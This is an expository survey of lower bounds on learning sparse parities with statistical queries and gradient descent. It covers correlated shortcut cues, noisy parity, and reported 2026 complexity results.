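# Statistical-query and gradient-signal lower bounds on learning complex features, with and without an easier correlated cue

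## Parities, gradients and the two kinds of feature

Nearly all neural networks learn by gradient descent. A computer measures the network's average error on some data, works out which small change to each of the network's internal numbers would lower that error, makes the changes, and repeats. This works for a wide range of tasks, but some functions that are simple to define are very slow to learn this way, because no average over the data provides partial information about the answer. The standard example is parity, which is whether the number of −1s among a few hidden input bits is even or odd. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have proved lower bounds for such functions, which are theorems about the minimum amount of data or computation that every learning method of a given type needs.

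Training data often contain a shortcut, an easy pattern that predicts most of the labels, alongside a harder pattern that predicts all of them. Networks tend to learn the shortcut first. How long they then take to learn the harder pattern depends on how much gradient remains for it, and that gradient is again an average over the data.

### Parities

An input is a string of n bits, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), each equal to +1 or −1. Unless otherwise specified, all 2ⁿ strings are equally likely. The parity of a set S of k positions, written χ_S(x), is the product of the bits at those positions. It equals +1 when an even number of those bits are −1, and −1 otherwise. The degree of the parity is k.

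*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) describes the learning task with a light bulb. A wall has n switches, k of which control the bulb. Flipping any one of those k toggles the bulb, however the other switches are set. The learner gets random switch settings, each with the resulting state of the bulb, and must identify the k switches.

What makes this hard is a fact about correlation. The correlation of two functions f and g is the average of f(x)g(x) over all inputs. For functions with values ±1 it equals the share of inputs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree, so a correlation of 0 means that one predicts the other no better than a coin toss. Any two different parities have correlation exactly 0, even if their sets overlap. Three bits are enough to check this for x₁x₂ and x₂x₃:

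| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁x₂ | x₂x₃ | product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The last column has four +1s and four −1s, so it averages to 0. O'Donnell proves the general case the same way, in a few lines, in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*. Multiplying two parities squares every bit they share, and those bits drop out because (±1)² = 1. This leaves the parity of the bits that belong to only one of the two sets. If the sets differ, at least one bit remains, and a product of independent fair ±1 bits averages to 0.

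Suppose the label is the parity of four hidden bits, and someone guesses three of them correctly and one wrongly. The parity of the guessed bits matches the label on exactly half of all inputs, just as it would if none of the guessed bits were correct. Every wrong set gets this same score. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) points out that a learner that works by correlations therefore gets no feedback until its guess is exactly right.

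Parities are also the building blocks of every other function of bits. There are 2ⁿ of them (the constant 1 counts as the parity of the empty set), and any function f of n bits is a weighted sum of parities in exactly one way. The weight on χ_S, known as a Fourier coefficient, is simply the correlation of f with χ_S. O'Donnell works this out for the majority function on three bits, which outputs whichever value occurs more often:

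Maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

For the input (+1, +1, −1), the right-hand side is ½ + ½ − ½ + ½ = 1, which is the majority value. The squared weights of a ±1-valued function always sum to 1, and here each of the four squares is ¼. Majority has correlation ½ with each single bit, so one average per bit is enough to find which bits matter. A parity of three bits has all its weight on one term, the product of all three, so the averages for single bits and pairs are zero.

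*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) defines the degree of a function, written as a weighted sum of parities, as the size of the largest parity with a nonzero weight. The majority of three bits and the parity of three bits both have degree 3 by this definition, so degree alone cannot explain why a function is slow to learn.

### Networks and their gradients

The learner in most of the theory is a two-layer network. It computes

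ŷ(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_r σ(w_r·x + b_r) + β

where each w_i·x is a weighted sum of the input bits and σ is a fixed nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z). Each of the r terms is a neuron, and r is the width. The weights a and w and the offsets b and β are the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The sign of ŷ is the predicted label; its size acts as a confidence.

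Such a network can easily represent a parity, but finding the weights is hard. For two bits, x₁x₂ = σ(x₁ + x₂) + σ(−x₁ − x₂) − 1. When the bits agree, one of the two neurons outputs 2 and the total is +1; when they disagree, both output 0 and the total is −1. For k bits, Barak and colleagues put the minimum width at k neurons.

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction is. The squared loss is ½(y − ŷ)², where y is the true label and ŷ is the prediction. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yŷ)), is close to 0 when ŷ is large and has the right sign, and grows roughly in proportion to the size of ŷ when the sign is wrong. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the average loss, one for each parameter. Each training step multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameters.

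For the squared loss, the derivative with respect to a parameter θ is minus the average of

(y − ŷ) × ∂ŷ/∂θ

The factor y − ŷ is the residual, the part of the label that the network does not yet account for. Theorists often choose starting weights that cancel, so that the network outputs 0 on every input. The residual is then the label itself, and every entry of the gradient is, up to its sign, the correlation between the label and some function of the input. This is where parities and gradients meet: if the label is a parity, each entry of that starting gradient is one Fourier coefficient of ∂ŷ/∂θ. The logistic loss behaves in the same way at the start, except that the residual is y/2. (Some papers double the logistic loss, which removes the difference.)

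The population gradient is an average over the whole distribution of inputs, which for 51 bits means more than two quadrillion strings. In practice, the computer estimates it by averaging over a batch of B random examples. For a quantity that never exceeds 1 in size, the typical error of this estimate is at most 1/√B, which is about 0.18 for a batch of 32 and 0.01 for a batch of 10,000. An entry of size g therefore stands out from the noise only after about 1/g² examples. These can be spread over many batches, because taking small steps also averages out the noise.

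In online training, every batch contains new examples, so the number of examples is the number of steps times the batch size, and the network cannot do well by memorizing. Most of the theory assumes this setting. Real projects more often make many passes over a fixed dataset. A network can then fit all the training labels while its error on new inputs stays at chance. Barak and colleagues observed this with parities on small datasets. The training error fell to zero first, and the error on new inputs dropped abruptly much later, a pattern known as grokking.

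### A hard feature and an easy cue

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, built a family of datasets that pair a parity with a shortcut. The label always equals one function of the input, the hard feature. A simpler function of other input bits, the easy cue, agrees with the label on most training examples, and the cue reliability, ρ, is the share on which it agrees. Their terms for these are "core feature", "spurious feature" and "confounder strength" λ.

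In one of the datasets that Qiu and colleagues compare with their bit strings, each picture joins a photograph of a car or truck to a handwritten 0 or 1. The vehicle determines the label, and the digit usually matches the label. A network that uses only the digit will score well in training but misclassify pictures where the two don't match.

With probability ρ, an example is drawn uniformly from the bit strings on which the cue and the hard feature agree, and with probability 1 − ρ, uniformly from those on which they disagree. The correlation between the cue and the label is therefore ρ − (1 − ρ) = 2ρ − 1. It is 0 at ρ = 0.5, where the cue does not help predict the label, and 1 at ρ = 1, where the cue and the hard feature are indistinguishable in the data. Examples on which the two agree are called majority examples and the rest minority examples, names unrelated to the majority function.

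Qiu and colleagues show that when the hard feature and the cue are parities on separate bits, the label has correlation 1 with the hard feature, 2ρ − 1 with the cue and 0 with every other parity. The cue adds one nonzero correlation but gives no information about which bits make up the hard feature.

### Eighteen examples

The running example has an input of n = 51 bits. An odd n simplifies some exact gradient calculations because a sum of 51 values of ±1 can never be zero. The hard feature is the parity of 4 hidden bits, the cue is the parity of 2 other bits, and the remaining 45 bits are irrelevant. We set ρ = 0.9, which gives the cue a correlation of 0.8 with the label. A network that uses only the cue is right on 90 percent of the training distribution and wrong on every minority example. A batch of 32 contains about three minority examples.

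There are 51 × 50 / 2 = 1,275 possible pairs of bits, but 249,900 possible sets of four. Singling out the right four takes at least 18 examples, because 17 labels can form only 2¹⁷ = 131,072 different patterns, while 18 can form 262,144. Random examples come close to this minimum. A wrong set of four matches each label with probability ½, so after 18 random examples about one wrong set, on average, still fits all of them. After 28, the chance that any does is below one in a thousand. In general, the number of examples required grows only as k log n.

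Finding the hidden set can also take little computation. If we write +1 as 0 and −1 as 1, each example becomes a linear equation modulo 2 in 51 unknowns, which record which bits belong to the set. About 60 examples almost always determine the answer, and Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds it quickly. The method needs clean labels, because a few wrong ones ruin it.

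Gradient training does far worse. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network online on parities of k = 2 to 4 bits out of n = 10 to 30. Nearly all succeeded, but the number of steps grew as a power of n with k in the exponent. This is close to the theoretical minimum for statistical-query learners, which work from approximate averages.

Reusing data reduces the number of distinct examples needed, but learning still takes a lot of computation. Edelman and colleagues did about 200,000 training runs on fixed datasets of 100 to 1,000,000 examples, with up to 100,000 steps at a batch size of 32. For a parity of 4 bits among 100, some of their networks succeeded in 96 to 98 percent of runs with 2,000 examples. That is about ninety times the minimum of 22 examples given by the counting argument, and the step limit let the network revisit each example up to 1,600 times.

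The cue adds almost nothing to the number of examples needed to identify the hard feature. One example in ten contradicts the cue, so a set of 18 has about an 85 percent chance of including at least one that does. Yet when Qiu and colleagues trained two-layer networks of width 100 online, simpler and more reliable cues delayed learning of the hard feature, partly because a cue that the network has already fitted weakens the gradient for everything else. The delay rose steeply once ρ passed a threshold, although the networks eventually learned the hard feature perfectly even at ρ = 0.99.

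## Statistical queries and the cost of finding a parity

Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, formally defined a statistical-query learner and proved that no such learner can find a hidden parity efficiently. The proof relies on little more than the fact that different parities have correlation 0.

### Asking for averages

A statistical-query learner never sees an individual example, an input x with its label y, and can only ask for averages. Each query consists of a function g(x, y), with values between −1 and 1, and a number τ, the tolerance. In return the learner gets some number v that satisfies

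|v − E[g(x, y)]| ≤ τ

where E[…] is the average over the data distribution. Theorists call the source of these answers an oracle. It may return any number in the permitted range, including the least helpful one, and a learner counts as successful only if it copes with every permitted answer. The learner can choose each query in light of the earlier answers. At the end it outputs a hypothesis, which is its rule for predicting labels.

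Kearns stated the definition for yes-or-no properties of a labelled example. The oracle returns the approximate probability that an example has the property, and Kearns calls τ the "allowed approximation error". *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis* (Blum, Furst and colleagues, 1994) uses functions with values ±1 and calls τ the tolerance. The proof below works for any g with values between −1 and 1, so it covers both versions.

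Kearns counts a learner as efficient only if each g is quick to compute and both the number of queries and 1/τ are bounded by a polynomial in n. Under these conditions, anyone with ordinary examples can simulate the oracle by averaging g over a random sample. As with an entry of the gradient, about 1/τ² examples are enough for one query. The same sample can be used for many queries, and if the learner picks them from a list of M possibilities, the sample size only has to grow with the logarithm of M.

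Without a lower limit on τ, the model would give the learner far too much power. Blum and colleagues point out that a learner with τ = 0 can find the label of any single input by asking whether that input with that label has a nonzero probability. Fifty such queries would reveal any parity on 50 bits. The learner would query the 50 strings that contain exactly one −1, and each label would show whether the position of the −1 belongs to the hidden set. But each string makes up only one part in 2⁵⁰ of the data, so a random sample would need about a quadrillion examples to include a given string.

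### Two parts of a query

Because the label is always +1 or −1, any query splits into a part that ignores the label and a part that is proportional to it:

g(x, y) = a(x) + y·b(x)

Here a(x) is half the sum of g(x, +1) and g(x, −1), and b(x) is half their difference. The average of g is therefore E[a(x)] + E[y·b(x)]. The first term does not depend on the target function, and a learner that knows the input distribution can compute it without labels. The second term is the correlation between the label and b(x).

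As an example, take the question of how often the label is +1 while bits 3 and 7 are equal. With uniformly random bits, the answer works out to

¼ + ¼E[y] + ¼E[y·x₃x₇]

This equals ½ if the label is x₃x₇ itself, and ¼ if it is any other parity of at least one bit.

A correlational query returns only the average of the label times a function of the input. When labels are ±1 and the input distribution is known, general queries provide no more information than correlational ones. They can provide more when labels take many values, because a general query can then transform the label first, for instance by squaring it.

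### Why label noise led to this model

Kearns introduced statistical queries as a way to design algorithms that tolerate wrong labels. In the noise model, which Dana Angluin and Philip Laird had proposed earlier, each label is independently wrong with probability η < ½.

Many standard algorithms fail under even a little label noise. Suppose the label is +1 exactly when all the bits in some hidden group are +1. A simple method starts with every bit as a candidate and removes any bit that equals −1 in an example labelled +1. With clean labels it never removes a bit in the hidden group, but a single wrong label can make it remove one. Kearns describes a more noise-tolerant version, which estimates how often each bit is −1 among the examples labelled +1 and removes only bits whose share is clearly above zero.

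This kind of repair works for every statistical-query algorithm. A flipped label changes the sign of y·b(x), so noise multiplies the correlation by a known factor:

E[noisy label × b(x)] = (1 − 2η) × E[y·b(x)]

To answer a query from noisy data, one estimates the left-hand side and divides by 1 − 2η. The division magnifies the sampling error, so the estimate needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples, which is 1.6 times as many when 10 percent of labels are wrong and 25 times as many when 40 percent are. If η is unknown, the algorithm can run once for each guess in a range and keep the hypothesis that best fits the noisy data.

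If a learner can learn a class of functions efficiently from statistical queries, it can also learn that class efficiently from noisy examples. Kearns found that nearly all the learning algorithms known at the time could be rewritten as statistical-query algorithms. The notable exception was parities, which had an efficient algorithm for clean examples but no known one for noisy examples.

### The statistical-query dimension

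Kearns proved the bound only for parities. Blum and colleagues generalized it to any class of functions using a single number, the statistical-query dimension. This is the largest d for which the class contains d functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/d³ in absolute value. It depends on the distribution of the inputs because the correlations do.

Different parities of k bits out of n have correlation 0 with one another when the inputs are uniform. The whole class therefore satisfies the condition, and its statistical-query dimension is n choose k, the number of possible hidden sets. Parities of any degree on n bits form a class of statistical-query dimension 2ⁿ. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of that class, the standard measure of how many random examples a class requires, is only about n. Few examples are enough to determine the hidden parity, but a learner restricted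 to averages needs an enormous number of queries to find it.

Blum and colleagues proved that for a class of dimension d, where d is at least 16, a learner whose tolerances are all d^(−1/3) or larger needs at least ½d^(1/3) queries to do even slightly better than guessing. They also proved that d queries with a tolerance of 1/(3d³) are always enough to beat guessing by a small margin. The learner takes a largest possible set of nearly uncorrelated functions and queries the label's correlation with each. The target must correlate noticeably with at least one of them, because otherwise it could be added to make a larger set.

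A decision tree with n leaves can compute the parity of log₂ n bits, and the number of such parities grows faster than any polynomial in n. The lower bound therefore also implies that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn all small decision trees under uniform inputs. Blum and colleagues note that this applies to ID3 and its variants, which build trees by choosing one split at a time from statistics of the data.

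### The proof for parities

Blum and colleagues have to account for small correlations between the functions. These correlations are zero for parities, which makes the argument short enough to give in full.

Let the label be χ_S, the parity of an unknown set S among N candidate sets. The learner's query g splits into a(x) + y·b(x), as above. The exact answer is E[a] plus the correlation of b with χ_S, which is the weight on χ_S when we write b as a weighted sum of parities. The squares of all the weights in this sum add up to the average of b², which is at most 1.

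Therefore b cannot correlate strongly with many parities. If r of the weights exceed τ in size, their squares add up to more than rτ², so r must be less than 1/τ². With τ = 0.1, fewer than 100 parities can have a correlation above 0.1 with b, whatever b is.

Suppose the oracle answers every query with E[a], which does not depend on the target. This answer is permitted whenever the true correlation is at most τ in size, and fewer than 1/τ² candidates violate that bound. Each query therefore eliminates fewer than 1/τ² candidates, so after q queries more than N − q/τ² remain consistent with every answer. Choosing queries adaptively does not help, because the answers contain no information about S.

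The learner must finally output a hypothesis h, a function with values ±1. By the same count, h has a correlation above τ with fewer than 1/τ² parities. So if (q + 1)/τ² is no larger than N, at least one candidate is consistent with all the answers and has a correlation of at most τ with h. On that target h is right on at most (1 + τ)/2 of the inputs, or 55 percent when τ = 0.1. A learner that guarantees anything better needs

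q > Nτ² − 1

queries. Nothing in the argument depends on how long the learner computes between queries or how complicated its query functions are.

The table gives the smallest number of queries that this inequality allows for inputs of 50 bits, one fewer than in the running example.

| Degree k | Candidate sets N | Queries needed at τ = 0.1 | Queries needed at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19,600 | 196 | 1 |
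| 4 | 230,300 | 2,303 | 23 |
| 5 | 2,118,760 | 21,187 | 211 |

The last column has fewer queries, but each needs about a hundred times as many examples to answer from data. For k = 4, a learner could make 2,303 queries at about 100 examples each or 23 queries at about 10,000 each. Either way, the total is about 230,000 evaluations, roughly one per candidate. Reusing a sample reduces the number of distinct examples but not the number of evaluations. For k = 3 and τ = 0.01, a single query needs about half as many examples as there are candidates, so the bound rules out almost nothing.

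A learner can find a parity of degree 4 by exhaustive search, querying the label's correlation with each χ_S in turn at a tolerance of 0.4. The answer is at least 0.6 for the right set and at most 0.4 for a wrong one, so 230,300 queries are always enough. The lower bound at that tolerance is 36,848 queries, so no learner in this model can improve on exhaustive search by more than a factor of about six.

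For a fixed degree k, the number of candidates N grows roughly as nᵏ/k!. When k = 4, going from 50 bits to 100 multiplies N by about 17. This growth is why powers of n with k in the exponent appear throughout work on learning parities.

### Hard classes and single functions

The theorem shows that every learner fails on some target in the class, and that target can depend on the learner. People often misread this as meaning that each parity is hard to learn. But a program that always outputs x₁x₂x₃x₄ learns that parity perfectly with no queries, and a class that contains only one function has dimension 1.

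Prior knowledge lowers the bound for the same reason. If the learner knows that the four relevant bits lie among ten particular positions, only 210 candidates remain, and at τ = 0.1 the bound drops to two queries.

Bad targets are common, though. Suppose a learner makes 230 queries at τ = 0.1 about a parity of 4 bits out of 50. It eliminates fewer than 23,000 of the 230,300 candidates, so for about nine targets in ten the tolerance permits an uninformative answer to every query. Kearns also averages over targets in his proof. He draws the target at random from all 2ⁿ parities and shows that the exact answer to a fixed query has a variance of at most 1/2ⁿ⁺² across targets. For 50 bits, that means a typical deviation of at most about 0.000000015, which any practical tolerance would hide.

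Making random choices doesn't help the learner either. Blum and colleagues observe that if the target is also random, a randomized learner that makes too few queries still eliminates only a small fraction of the candidates and ends up with an error close to ½. If a learner's starting point favours no input position over any other, as with a network's usual random weights, then all parities of the same degree are equally hard for it, and the bound applies to each one individually.

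### Gaussian elimination

With clean labels, Gaussian elimination finds a hidden parity among n input bits in a number of steps that grows roughly as n³, which is 125,000 for 50 bits. The parity's degree doesn't affect the speed, so elimination finds a parity of 25 bits as quickly as a parity of three, even though there are about 126 trillion ways to choose 25 bits out of 50.

A case with three bits shows where the method departs from statistical queries. Write +1 as 0 and −1 as 1 again, and let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the unknowns. Suppose the data contain these examples:

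- input 110 with label 1, so s₁ + s₂ = 1 (modulo 2)
- input 011 with label 1, so s₂ + s₃ = 1
- input 111 with label 0, so s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

Adding the first equation to the third cancels s₁ and s₂ and leaves s₃ = 1. The second equation then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the label is the parity of bits 1 and 3.

Adding two equations creates a new valid example, in this case the input 001 with label 1. Doing so requires the exact labels of two inputs together. A statistical query returns only the average of a function of single examples, accurate to within a tolerance, so no sequence of efficient queries can reproduce this step. Kearns used this contrast to show that learning from statistical queries is strictly weaker than learning from examples. The lower bound applies only to learners that rely on statistical queries, so a learner that uses data differently can avoid it.

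### What noise does to elimination

The step that makes elimination fast also makes it fragile. If each label is wrong with probability η, the sum of m equations is correct with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2η)ᵐ

If each equation has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, a sum of two equations is right 82 percent of the time, a sum of ten about 55 percent, and a sum of 25 about 50.2 percent. Solving for one of 50 unknowns typically combines about 25 equations, so the result is hardly better than a coin toss.

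One remedy is to pick 50 independent equations, solve them, test the resulting set on other examples, and start again if it fails. All 50 labels are correct with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about one in 194, so a computer would finish in moments. With 1,000 bits the chance falls to about one in 6 × 10⁴⁵. Noisy parity is called hard because of how the computation grows with the number of bits, so a 50-bit problem can still be within reach.

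When the hidden set is small, noise barely affects the number of examples needed. For a parity of 4 bits out of 50 with 10 percent of labels wrong, 100 examples are almost always enough to pick out the right set. It matches at least 80 of the labels with a probability above 99.9 percent, while the chance that any of the 230,299 wrong sets does so is below one in 7,000. The hard part is searching through the candidates, which is easy for 4 bits out of 50 but not for 10 bits out of 1,000, where there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets.

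Barak and colleagues write that researchers believe learning a parity of k bits takes a number of steps that grows as n to a power proportional to k, even when the noise rate is very small and shrinks as n grows. The belief covers every algorithm, not only those that use statistical queries. Michael Alekhnovich first conjectured it explicitly in 2003, and several cryptographic schemes depend on it. If the conjecture is right, a small amount of label noise removes the only great advantage that other methods have over statistical queries.

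Some improvement on exhaustive search is possible. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, answered Kearns's question of whether learning from noisy examples and learning from statistical queries are equally powerful by showing that they are not. Its algorithm learns noisy parities of any degree in slightly subexponential time, meaning that the running time grows a little more slowly than 2 to a fixed multiple of n.

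When the hidden set lies within roughly the first log n × log log n bits, the same algorithm runs in polynomial time. No statistical-query learner can do this, because those bits have about n^(log log n) different parities, more than any polynomial in n, and all of them are uncorrelated with one another. So some noisy problems can be solved in polynomial time, but not with statistical queries. This family is special, though, because the learner knows in advance which short stretch of the input matters, while in the sparse problem the relevant bits can be anywhere.

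### Results from 2026

In October 2026, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about the difficulty of computation, turned out to be false. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula built from clauses of three variables can be made true, needs at least 2^(cn) steps, where n is the number of variables and c is some fixed constant above zero. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI published an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n.

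Many lower bounds in computer science assumed the hypothesis and are no longer supported by it, although Fortnow adds that their conclusions could still be true. The statistical-query bound for parities is unaffected because, as Kearns and also Blum and colleagues stress, their proofs use no unproven assumptions about computation. The count of candidates above would hold even if every problem in NP had a fast algorithm.

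The belief that noisy parity is hard is an unproven conjecture, so an algorithm could refute it. The new algorithm does not directly do so. Fortnow notes that it brings nothing new for problems such as Subset Sum, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The straightforward translation of noisy parity also adds too many. A typical equation involves about n/2 of the n unknown bits, and expressing it in three-variable clauses requires extra variables. About n equations then need on the order of n² variables in total. A running time with an exponent slightly smaller than n² is much worse than that of trying all 2ⁿ sets.

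There has been progress on a related problem, learning with errors, in which the equations use arithmetic modulo a larger number and the errors are small shifts instead of flipped bits. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) proves that an algorithm solves certain versions of it in about 2^(n/log log n) steps, up to a constant in the exponent. That is still far from polynomial, and the result does not cover binary equations with a small hidden set. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), an exposition that ChatGPT wrote at Nigel Smart's prompting, applies the method behind the 3-SAT result to versions with extra algebraic structure. Its running times are conditional on a theorem from the preprints it builds on, and the attack would start to help only at astronomically large problem sizes.

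None of these results gives a faster algorithm for sparse noisy parity, so the 2003 conjecture still stands. Its main support is that nobody has found such an algorithm in more than twenty years. The Exponential Time Hypothesis had a similar and slightly longer record, dating from 1999, which is a reason to be less confident in the conjecture than before.

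## Gradient descent as a statistical-query learner

The lower bound on queries also applies to gradient training under three conditions, each of which is known to fail in some cases. Each entry of the gradient must be an average that a statistical query could return. The averages used in training must contain some error. The target must be one of the hard members of its class, since the theorem only guarantees that some member is hard.

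### Each entry of the gradient is a query

For the squared loss, the first condition takes one line of algebra. Multiplying out the derivative, which is minus the average of (y − ŷ) × ∂ŷ/∂θ, gives

E[ŷ × ∂ŷ/∂θ] − E[y × ∂ŷ/∂θ]

The first average can be computed without labels. The second is the correlation between the label and ∂ŷ/∂θ, a function of the input that the current weights determine. Each entry of the gradient is therefore the answer to a correlational query plus a known quantity. If the label is χ_S, that answer is the Fourier coefficient of ∂ŷ/∂θ on S at every step of training.

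When y is ±1, the gradient of the logistic loss also depends on the label only through its correlation with ∂ŷ/∂θ, because the derivative of the loss with respect to ŷ is ½tanh(ŷ/2) − ½y.

The split relies on an input distribution that doesn't depend on the target. This holds for uniform bits but not for the datasets with a cue. At ρ = 0.9, the product of the four hidden bits and the two cue bits equals +1 on 90 percent of the inputs, so the inputs alone carry information about the hidden set. The first average therefore also changes with the target, and a fitted cue weakens the gradient for the hard feature through this dependence.

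### Gradient variance

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) measures how much the gradient depends on the target. For fixed weights, each target h in a class H has its own average gradient. The gradient variance is the mean squared distance between the average gradient for a randomly drawn h and the mean of these gradients over all targets in H. It does not include the noise from small batches. If the variance is tiny, the gradient is nearly the same whichever target is the true one.

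Suppose the functions in H have correlation 0 with one another and an average square of at most 1. Then the variance is at most

G² / |H|

where |H| is the number of functions in the class and G² is an upper limit on the average squared length of the vector of derivatives ∂ŷ/∂θ. For the squared loss, this follows from the same fact as the query bound: the squared correlations of one function with all the members of H add up to at most that function's average square. Averaging over H and adding up the parameters gives the result. It also holds for ±1 labels and any loss that depends only on yŷ and has a slope of at most 1, which includes the logistic loss.

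If ∂ŷ/∂θ never exceeds 1 in absolute value, a gradient entry varies across the 249,900 candidate parities of the running example with a standard deviation of at most 0.002. Detecting a difference that small takes about 250,000 examples, or roughly one per candidate. If the target can be a parity of any degree on 51 bits, the standard deviation falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks on random parities. Each of d bits belonged to the hidden set with probability ½, and the network had one hidden layer of 10d ReLU neurons, more than enough to represent any parity on d bits. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew. At around 30 bits, it stayed at chance in runs of up to 50,000 steps. A set drawn this way from 30 bits has about 15 members, so this result is compatible with the success of Barak and colleagues, whose hidden sets had at most four.

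Another of their experiments used a much smaller parity. Each input was k pictures, each showing a straight line, and the label was the parity of the number of lines that sloped downwards. Networks trained only on this label succeeded with one or two pictures but failed completely with three, even after 20,000 steps. When training also used the slope of each line as a label, networks succeeded with up to four pictures within 2,500 steps. The network could evidently learn to recognize slopes and multiply the results, but with the parity label alone, the gradient carried too little information about the slopes for training to get started.

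### Other input distributions

Different parities are uncorrelated only when the bits are uniform. If each bit instead equals +1 with probability ¾, and so has mean ½, the parity of four bits has correlation ⅛ with each of those bits and only 1/32 with every other bit. A few thousand examples are enough to tell the two groups apart, so the hidden set is easy to find even though the function is the same.

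Takhanov (2025), in *The informativeness of the gradient revisited*, proved a more general variance bound that includes this dependence on the inputs. It uses two properties of the problem. One is pairwise independence: a class has it if, for any two different inputs x and x′, the labels h(x) and h(x′) of a random target look like two independent draws. The other is the probability that two random inputs coincide. (The collision entropy is minus the logarithm of this probability.) For losses with a bounded slope, the variance of a gradient entry is at most a constant times

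E[(∂ŷ/∂θ)²] × (ε + √P(x = x′))

where ε measures how far the class is from pairwise independence. The bound allows targets with many values and a wide range of losses, but this generality has a cost. The class of all parities on n bits is pairwise independent, apart from the input on which every bit is +1, and two uniform inputs coincide with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Takhanov's bound on the variance is therefore about 2^(−n/2), while the bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues is about 2⁻ⁿ.

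Takhanov applies the result mainly to learning with errors, a relative of noisy parity that uses arithmetic modulo a larger number. With 544 unknowns and a modulus of about 1,000, typical sizes in cryptography, the bound on the variance contains a factor of about 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. That factor grows quickly if the inputs come from a smaller range. Takhanov cites results from SALSA, an earlier neural-network attack, on a problem with 50 unknowns. SALSA recovered the whole secret when the inputs covered the lowest 40 percent of the range, but only about 80 percent of the secret when they covered 65 percent. These results fit the theory but don't confirm it, because a larger bound allows learning but doesn't guarantee it. Suitable inputs are exponentially rare, so attackers have to construct them by heavy preprocessing.

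### Gradients with limited precision

A tiny difference in the gradient still identifies the target if the gradient is exact. The bound on the number of steps therefore needs some error in the gradient, and Edelman and colleagues state it in a form that separates the resources involved. Let r be the number of parameters (not the width, as before), T the number of steps, τ the largest error in any gradient entry, and N the number of candidate parities of degree k. Assume that ∂ŷ/∂θ never exceeds 1 in size. If

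rT / (τ²δ) ≤ N/2

then there is some parity of degree k for which, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random starting weights, the first T steps are statistically independent of the target.

The proof compares training with a hypothetical run in which every label is 0. At the same weights, the two gradients differ in each entry by one Fourier coefficient, and the average square of that coefficient over the N candidates is at most 1/N. T steps involve only rT entries, so if N is large enough, then for some parity and most starting weights, all of these differences are within the tolerance. The gradient errors can then cancel every difference, so the weights follow the same path as in the run with all labels 0.

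A network of width 100 on 51 bits has about 5,300 parameters. Setting τ = 0.01 takes a batch of about 10,000 examples. With this τ and δ = 0.5, the formula gives the following:

| Degree k | Candidate sets | Steps guaranteed to be uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 249,900 | 0 |
| 8 | 637 million | 3 |
| 10 | 12.8 billion | 60 |
| 15 | 3.2 trillion | 15,000 |
| 25 | 248 trillion | 1.2 million |

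For the running example, the theorem does not rule out even learning in a single step. A batch of 32 raises τ to about 0.18, but the limit on T is still below one. At k = 10, the 60 uninformative steps correspond to about 600,000 examples, which is a modest amount of training.

The bound is weak at small k because it covers every model with r parameters. One such model has a separate parameter for each candidate set and outputs the sum of θ_S χ_S(x). If all its parameters start at 0, the first gradient under the squared loss is −1 for the right set and 0 for every other, so one step is enough. Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, note that when k is fixed, a network of polynomial size can have all of these products in its first layer. An ordinary network doesn't have them built in, so it may need far more steps than the bound guarantees.

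### Adversarial and random errors

The proof also allows for the worst possible errors within the tolerance. Errors in real training come from sampling and rounding, and they aren't chosen to hide the target. Sampling errors average to zero, so a small consistent signal can build up over many steps.

For large classes, the proof needs only extremely small errors. Takhanov adapts a theorem by Ohad Shamir for a gradient whose variance is at most δ³ at all weights. Errors of size δ can then keep training independent of the target for p/δ steps, with probability at least 1 − p over the choice of target. At a variance of 10⁻⁶⁰, roughly the value for parities of any degree on 200 bits, errors of 10⁻²⁰ could keep training independent of the target for 10¹⁸ steps for 99 percent of targets. Rounding errors in standard 32-bit arithmetic are many orders of magnitude larger, but they are not adversarial,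 so this is not quite a proof about real computers.

Abbe and Sandon replaced the adversarial errors with random noise. Their analysis uses the cross-predictability of a class, which they define by drawing two functions F and F′ independently from it and averaging the square of their correlation:

E over F, F′ of (E[F(x)F′(x)])²

For random parities of degree k, the correlation is 1 if both draws give the same set and 0 otherwise, so the cross-predictability is 1/N, or about 0.000004 for 4 bits out of 51. The statistical-query dimension counts nearly uncorrelated functions, while cross-predictability averages over all pairs, so it also applies when some functions in the class are strongly correlated.

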